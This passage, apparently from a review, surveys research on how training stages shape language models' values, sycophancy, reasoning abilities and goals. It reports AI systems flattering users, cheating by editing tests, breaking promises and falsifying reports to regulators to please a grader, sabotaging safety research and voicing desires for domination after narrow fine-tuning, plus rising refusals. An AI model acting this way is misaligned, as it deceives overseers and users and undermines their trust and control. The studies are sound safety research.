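In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that models take on contested subjects. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and repeated the questions throughout SFT and preference training. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

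SFT changed these positions quickly. Tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Tuning on Alpaca's instruction data hardly changed neutrality but raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had picked up the tendencies of their data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The creators of these datasets wanted to improve instruction following, not to teach opinions about immigration.

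The researchers then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, using DPO, SimPO and PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm in many RLHF systems). They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which understates some of their results. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Still, most changes were smaller than those from SFT on WildChat.

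The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed in style, so the training gave the model little information about values. To test whether this explained the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer for a position and one against it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO shifted Llama 3 3B towards support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO shifted it by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, which the SFT model rarely gave, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

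Weakening the KL penalty let PPO move the model further, as the theory of preference tuning predicts. The small effect of ordinary preference data on values therefore comes from the data, not the training method. A developer could probably use preference training to change a model's politics.

Some of the effect attributed to SFT here may come from preference training. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as inclined towards neutral replies and refusals, and that habit could have begun in OpenAI's preference stage. Effects of preference training can be misattributed to pretraining in the same way when the pretraining data contains chatbot text. The experiment also does not test how much pretraining contributed to the values.

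A test on commercial models also points to SFT. For the 2026 post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual SFT, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through all the later training. The two sets scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating in a programming task and a sample of real user prompts. The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

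This experiment shows the combined effect of pretraining and SFT, but not how much each contributes. In a follow-up, the Google DeepMind team reports that deleting SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it. Models may pick up traits from examples that don't obviously display them, or the traits may come partly from pretraining.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

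The Gemini result shows the effect of later training in one recipe, and a different reward could do more. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in others. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model then wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the replies. The method trains a model on judgements of how good its answers are, as RLHF does, though it is not classic RLHF.

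The researchers trained one model on a mixture of 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% trait data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations of the same kind as the trait data, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The researchers then compared the models on 53 other evaluations, covering subjects including deception, cheating, safety and health. They also trained several variants to find out what caused the gains.

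| What the 5% contained | Evaluations | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trait data from all domains | 53 of many kinds | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
| Trait data without health or science | 10 on physical and mental health | Gains similar to those with all domains |
| Trait data from health only | 19 outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
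| All domains, but rewards for general helpfulness | 10 of several kinds | No significant improvement |

The last row isolates the effect of the reward most directly. That model trained on the same conversations, so extra practice with difficult situations cannot explain the gains. With the trait reward, the model improved significantly on seven of those ten evaluations.

The health-only model also improved on tests that differed from its training. When given programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, while the baseline scored 0.136. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning was 0.663, up from 0.595. The reward may have strengthened a general tendency towards honesty rather than a set of rules about medical advice. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that narrow training in bad behaviour also generalises, making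 models worse overall.

In one example from the evaluations, a user who was stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, said they would be home alone and asked only for calm films to watch. The baseline model recommended films. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, advised the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist how to stop safely, and then suggested films in case the user was already on a supervised plan.

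Of the 44 improvements in the main comparison, only 30 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The extra refusals don't account for most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

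The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It beat the baseline on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real users, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The improvement therefore extends to realistic prompts, though it may be smaller there than the headline figure. Because all the models shared the same earlier training, the experiment shows that the reward caused the improvement, but it cannot show how much the transfer depended on concepts such as honesty that the model had learned in pretraining.

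### Persistence under pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour, first with prompts that told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt for a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model was not simply ignoring prompts.

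They then fine-tuned models to give false or unsafe medical advice. The trait-trained model still got worse at health tasks, but it kept more of its good behaviour elsewhere. The table shows how far scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
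| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The comparison model in this test had no reinforcement learning. As the researchers point out, the results therefore don't show whether good behaviour was harder to remove because of the trait rewards or whether a large amount of any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. The test with hostile prompts avoids this problem because it used the baseline with equal compute. However, it covered only health, and a prompt is a much weaker intervention than further training.

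### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement, for example by dropping a correct answer because a user suggests a wrong one. Many researchers attribute it to preference training. Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that people comparing answers can favour those that match a user's beliefs, and that a model trained on these comparisons learns to agree.

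Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* how tests of base models have complicated this explanation. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy increased with size in Google's PaLM base models, and that instruction tuning increased it further. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while Gupta and colleagues (2026) concluded that base models "barely cave".

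Part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. That number depends on how strongly the user's claim influences the model, but also on how confident the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two. They measure a model's lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one, then see how much the suggestion reduces it:

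push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its original answer and 0.20 to a wrong alternative, so the log-odds favour the original by ln 3, or about 1.1. A tuned model assigns the same answers 0.95 and 0.01, which raises that margin to about 4.6. If a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds towards the wrong answer by 2 in both models, the base model switches to the wrong answer, while the tuned model keeps its original one. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

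Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. They used multiple-choice questions and varied who made the suggestion. Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to someone with a record of being wrong, and its post-trained versions ranked the sources in the same order. Post-training changed the strength of these effects and made the models more confident in their own answers.

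Pretraining therefore explains why models defer to claims in a prompt, and why they defer to some people more than others. They probably learn this from predicting human text, in which answers that experts endorse are more likely to be right. Some of this deference is reasonable, but it becomes a fault when the model has good grounds to reject the claim.

The other kind of sycophancy appeared only when the user objected after the model had answered. Base models largely kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models abandoned answers they had been confident in about as often as answers they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance than a response to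 evidence.

Giving way to objections therefore comes mainly from post-training, but preference training cannot be its only source, because models trained only with SFT did it too. Blank and colleagues (2026) found that the behaviour grows mostly at the preference stage, which is compatible with it starting during SFT. The evidence on base models is somewhat uncertain, since a model not trained in conversation may not treat an objection as something to answer.

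Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how the preference stage can make agreement more common. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, and let C be the same average over the answers that don't endorse the belief. Ideal RLHF then changes the share by

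p(1 − p)(A − C) / (pA + (1 − p)C)

The share rises if A is larger than C and falls if A is smaller. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, that agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting the user earns 0.5, and that β is 0.5. RLHF would raise the share of agreeing answers to about 40%. With the rewards reversed, the share would fall to about 8%. If only 1% of the starting answers agreed, the original rewards would raise the share to less than 3%.

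In this account, the starting model supplies the agreeing answers and the reward determines whether they spread. That may also explain why Perez and colleagues found no effect of RLHF, if their rewards happened not to favour agreement on the questions they asked. Agreement can sometimes spread even when the average reward favours correction, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh that average when the penalty is weak. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often differed between agreeing and correcting answers, and that behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried.

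OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this explanation. The company withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the problem to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it describes how a change in the reward could make an existing tendency much stronger.

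Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. In their summary of the beneficial-trait study, Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the trait-trained model was less sycophantic than the baseline on an evaluation based on Perez and colleagues' work. Both models had the same pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning, and differed only in the 5% of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness.

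## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or goals the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards is the hardest test of the claim that post-training only elicits what a model learned in pretraining. An automatic check can reward a solution that nobody had thought of, whereas preference fine-tuning can only reward answers that people or a reward model recognise as better. Developers can also keep training against the check for as long as the model improves. If even this kind of training only made existing abilities more reliable, it would be surprising if preference tuning did more. But an ability gained from verifiable rewards is not evidence that RLHF or DPO adds any.

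On familiar kinds of problems, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model more reliable. It can also extend what a model can do, mainly on problems slightly harder than those it could already solve. Evidence from one of OpenAI's models suggests that it can change a model's goals too.

### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

A model that fails a problem once may still solve it on another attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They reasoned that if RL teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

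If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over a test with two problems, pass@1 can rise while pass@128 falls.

| Model | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks once. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems in 128 attempts, while the trained model would probably fail to solve problem B.

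Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RL directly after pretraining, testing Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During another training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Results were similar on programming and visual problems, although the RL in those tests started from instruction-tuned models.

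With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Programs are harder to guess than numbers because they have to pass a set of tests. The base models evidently could solve many of these problems, though they rarely did so on any given attempt.

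Their further claim, that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, has weaker support. It rests partly on the finding, from only two problems, that the base model gave high average probability to the trained model's answers. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide a few tokens that the base model would seldom choose.

Pass@128 can also hide large improvements. If RL had raised the per-sample success rate on problem B from 2% to 50%, a huge improvement for users, pass@128 for the whole test could only have risen from 96% to 100%. A flat score at large k is good evidence that the base model could already reach the answers, but no evidence that RL made little difference.

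By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger model beat its base model at every value of k. Training on the stronger model's reasoning apparently added abilities that RL on the model's own attempts had not.

### One format out of several

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's pretraining data contained, which makes it hard to tell what RL has amplified. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, most of them with 150 million parameters. Besides ordinary mathematical text, the data included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 were written as code, in a different style for each, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were written in prose. The researchers then trained the models with RL on school maths problems, with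 a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

One model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the RL problems. Its pass@1 rose fastest during the switch, but its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. Other data mixtures also led to a single dominant format.

RL usually made the base model's most accurate format dominant, even if another was more common. One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet RL made TinyGSM's format dominant, which was the more accurate of the two. A second base model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, produced a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM's was still more accurate, but RL made OpenMathInstruct1's format dominant and the final model performed worse.

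Pretraining supplied the possible output formats, but the base model's outputs did not reliably predict which one a model would settle on during reinforcement learning. The result also depended on model size. Models with a billion parameters tended to settle on prose, even when smaller models with the same pretraining data settled on code.

RL also improved a model that had seen only TinyGSM in pretraining, so choosing a format does not explain the whole improvement, although part of the change was that the model followed TinyGSM's conventions more strictly. The effect of the KL penalty is less clear. In *Echo Chamber*, a stronger penalty preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, whereas Yue and colleagues found that adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and sharply lowered pass@128.

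### Sampling the base model differently

If RL only concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of every complete answer to a power α and rescaling:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1 makes likely answers more likely. Lowering the temperature does something similar to one token at a time, regardless of where each token leads. Suppose that first step A leads to one solution with probability 0.40, while first step B leads to three different solutions with probability 0.20 each. At α = 2, sharpening complete answers gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. Lowering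 the temperature to the same degree squares the total probability of each step, which gives A 0.40² = 0.16 and B 0.60² = 0.36, so B remains more likely. Sharpening complete answers can therefore favour a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or discards the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version, without checking whether either is correct. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

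On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the method nearly matched a model trained with RL on mathematical data. It did better than the RL model on programming tasks, which the RL training had not covered. Its repeated samples also stayed varied. However, the method is slow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cites a figure of about 8.8 times the computation of standard sampling on MATH500.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with a copy they had trained by RL. On MATH500, Karan and Du's method raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained copy scored 84.4%. On the much harder problems of the AIME competition, the method brought no consistent gain. The sampler may be partly responsible, because the share of responses that ended without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The result still counts against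 the idea that RL is only sharpening.

They then ran both models on the same unfinished answer at every step. When the models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice, and otherwise it used the base model's. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The table shows how often this and simpler changes led to a correct answer on 120 AIME problems.

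| Who wrote the answer | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the gain, which looks like pure elicitation. Most of the rest depended on later choices that the base model did not make by default, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce their effect.

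The average answer was 6,217 tokens long, nearly twice the length of the base model's own answers, and about 250 of those tokens were borrowed. The base model could carry out most of the steps, while RL had improved the decisions about which step to take next. Whether those decisions count as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined, since the base model presumably gave many of the borrowed tokens some probability. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the combination kept much of the variety that RL had removed.

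### Problems that give no signal

The usual RL algorithm for these tasks, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares every answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer fails, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method as fitting the model to its own successful answers, so that method also has nothing to fit when every answer fails.

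Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to explain Yue and colleagues' results, and then tried to overcome it. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of them already instruction-tuned, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then tried a different method. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts or not at all, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with RL. Average pass@256 was then 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models.

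The improvement came from RL and the teacher's solutions together, since the solutions brought in outside information. But just 20 examples a round were enough for RL to learn from problems that had previously offered no signal.

RL can sometimes get past this obstacle without a teacher. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so practice on problems it sometimes solves may bring harder ones within reach. Several experiments have found such gains. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues used prolonged reinforcement learning to improve performance on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models did badly on. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RL could combine functions in ways the base model could not.

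### A controlled test of all the stages

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, set out to explain why such experiments disagree. They trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic problems, so they knew exactly what each stage of training had covered. Their generator builds a network of quantities linked by arithmetic operations and turns it into a story about a subject such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of operations sets the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the final number and every intermediate step were right.

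Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied RL to problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model, given 128 attempts | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solved nearly all | Better pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | Solved some | Better pass@128 after training on 11–14 operations |
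| 15–20 operations | Solved almost none | Better pass@128 after training on 11–14 operations |

Training on the best-chosen problems raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Models learned little new from problems that were too easy, and problems that were too hard gave them too few successes to learn from. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this explains the conflicting results of earlier studies. Yue and colleagues had tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities had used tasks rare in pretraining.

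Pass@128 can rise without a model learning a new kind of reasoning. Suppose a base model gets each operation right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve a 10-operation problem in 2.8% of attempts and a 20-operation problem in 0.08%. Given 128 attempts, it would have a 97% chance of solving the first at least once, but only a 10% chance of solving the second. If practice on problems of intermediate length raised its accuracy on each operation to 95%, it would solve the 20-operation problem in 36% of single attempts and almost certainly within 128. That would reproduce the pattern in the table without teaching the model any new operation. The same change can therefore be described as making existing skills more reliable when measured on single operations, and as adding an ability when measured on whole problems.

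The second experiment tested whether skills transfer to a new setting. Pretraining now covered problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. RL then used problems of every length in both. RL failed to transfer the skills when the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60%. On the harder problems, many of the correct solutions had structures unlike those the models had seen in the first setting, so the models were not simply copying old solutions and changing the nouns. One per cent of the pretraining data could be as much as 100 million tokens.

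With the same compute, midtraining on problems with 11–14 operations followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on midtraining gave the best single-attempt scores on problems with 11–14 operations, while spending most of it on RL worked better on those with 15–20. Song and colleagues, who used models of similar size, got better results for the same compute by mixing midtraining text into RL. Such overlaps between stages make it even harder to attribute an ability to one of them.

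Zhang, Neubig and Yue changed one training stage at a time in small models, so their results are strong evidence that RL can push a model past its base model's limits and that pretraining affects whether it does. The results cannot show where those limits lie for a commercial model. The 1% threshold was found in one synthetic world with two settings, whereas a large model has learned about millions of overlapping settings and may need far less exposure to any of them. In *Echo Chamber*, the format that RL favoured changed between 150 million and a billion parameters, so findings from small models may not hold for larger ones.

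Larger tests have begun to support the general pattern. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B solve school maths problems by various strategies, such as working backwards. The researchers supplied descriptions and examples of the strategies, then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, rather than a stronger model's, before starting RL. On six harder maths benchmarks, pass@64 ended 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than after RL alone. What a model has learned before RL evidently affects how much RL can improve it, in real models as well as synthetic ones. These experiments all used far less RL than leading developers now use, so they can't rule out RL adding more at that scale.

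### Whose preferences the model follows

Pass@k is a poor test of dispositions because a base model might produce almost any kind of conduct at least once in 128 attempts, and users mostly care about what a model does on the first. It is more useful to ask whether RL changes which goals a model ordinarily acts on.

During RL, a grader, which is a program or another model, scores each answer. The trained model may come to do what its users or developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The second tendency is called reward-seeking, and in theory varied training can favour it. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones.

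Usually the two tendencies lead to the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what developers want. The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a way to separate them:

1. The researchers generate thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second set reverses the preferences.
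2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, by ordinary text prediction. The documents describe what each party prefers, never how AI models behave.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in one RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. This counts against a general improvement in absorbing documents as the explanation, since that should have affected every pairing. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four main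 sets.

A further experiment tested honesty. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
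|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded, but more dishonest in the other case. A safety test that covered only the first case would have made further RL look like an improvement. The gap between the two cases was also much larger for the later version in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

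### What an elicitation account can reply

All four versions of o3 had the same pretraining, so the differences between them came from later training. That training rewarded success at tasks, yet it seems to have changed whose preferences the model acted on, including whether it kept a promise. This is hard to reconcile with the strict elicitation view that RL makes a model better at tasks but leaves its character as pretraining and earlier tuning set it.

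A defender of elicitation could point out that even the early version was somewhat sensitive to the grader. All the tested versions came from within the RL run, so the results don't show how o3's base model would have behaved. Pretraining text has many descriptions of students who write what the examiner wants to read and employees who do only what their targets measure. The base model may have already learned this pattern, and RL may have made it more common, much as it made TinyGSM's format dominant in *Echo Chamber*.

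Other results in the paper fit that reply fairly well. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding preference, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The model that had already favoured the grader before RL moved much further. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and documents about OpenAI's graders may have influenced Kimi less because a different company developed it.

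The reply defends the elicitation view by weakening it. Pretraining may have supplied the idea of pleasing an examiner, but RL would still have determined how often the model acted on it, which is what someone predicting its behaviour needs to know. Running the same test on the base model, with a prompt describing someone who works only for the examiner's approval, could narrow the disagreement. If the prompted model matched the late version of o3 across many tasks, pretraining probably supplied the whole pattern. If no prompt came close, RL probably added something the base model lacked.

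The evidence comes from one RL run and mostly from short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on false documents might alter a model in unintended ways. The method also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from another company, Anthropic, which reported that unspoken reasoning about graders grew over the training of Claude Fable 5.

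Højmark and colleagues' method could also help interpret OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, in which the model may have become more honest or may only have learned that graders reward honesty. Researchers could teach copies of that model that graders no longer reward honesty, then check whether the copies still tell the truth.

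## Narrow fine-tuning experiments and the theory that training selects a character

Højmark and colleagues taught o3 about graders and then measured what it did on coding tasks. Other researchers have used a related design to see how far the effects of narrow training spread. They train a finished assistant on a narrow set of examples, such as bad medical advice, and then ask it about another subject. The examples contain nothing about that subject, so any change there depends on how the network connects the two, which is largely determined by earlier training. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about behaviour in unfamiliar situations from this design, though it can't by itself separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier tuning.

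Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour often makes it behave worse in general, but the effect can be much smaller if the user's request makes that behaviour acceptable. A popular explanation is that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would give it. On this view, the model learned which traits go together during pretraining. The explanation fits most of the results, but in some cases it could have fitted the opposite result nearly as well.

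### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other assistants to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, in which users asked for programming help and the assistant always replied with code that had a security flaw. The user had not requested the flaw, and the assistant did not mention it. For instance, the code might handle a web form in a way that lets a stranger read the whole database. The tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

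The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the study. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models, with a control group trained on secure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

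| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not harm the two GPT models, so the security flaws in the insecure code must have caused their decline. The cause is less clear for Qwen3, which lost 11 points after training on secure code, about a third of what it lost after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente trained all the weights of the GPT models but only small adapters for the Qwen models, so differences between the families may partly come from the training method.

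Researchers have since produced the same effect with harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Reinforcement learning can cause it too. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that after the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The effect is most worrying in practice when it comes from cheating, because models sometimes learn to cheat on their own during ordinary training.

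Some questions also bring out far more misalignment than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked with activity from either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model. The narrow data may therefore start the change, while the earlier training stages help determine which questions bring it out.

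### The same answers to a different request

In one of Betley and colleagues' control conditions, the answers contained insecure code as before, but users asked for it and said they needed it for educational purposes. Models trained on this data showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests. The answers were nearly identical in the two conditions, so learning to produce insecure code can't be what misaligned the first group of models. Giving someone flawed code without a warning suggests malice or at least indifference, while giving it to a teacher who asked for an example is ordinary helpful behaviour.

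Inoculation prompting applies this finding. Developers can't always remove bad examples from their training data or stop reinforcement learning from rewarding a trick. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, therefore changed the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. To stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for example, they asked for code that works only on the test cases provided. The trained model then cheats less when users don't make that request. Across four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the abilities the researchers wanted to teach. Tan and colleagues (2025) studied the same technique, and Anthropic reports that asking Claude to cheat during training prevented the wider misalignment.

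Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt inoculates better if it strongly elicits the behaviour before any fine-tuning. One possible reason, unrelated to character, is that a model learns less from an answer it already gives a high probability. If a request for insecure code raises the probability of the insecure answer from 1% to 90%, the training loss on that answer falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, leaving little for training to change. Inoculation could therefore work partly by reducing how much the model learns, as well as by changing what the answer implies.

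Later tests showed that these methods don't remove the misalignment as completely as they first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the data and found significant misalignment when they added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Inoculated models behaved well on standard tests, but the inoculation prompt brought out misconduct that went beyond anything in the training data. So did harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training used answers the model had written itself or included reasoning.

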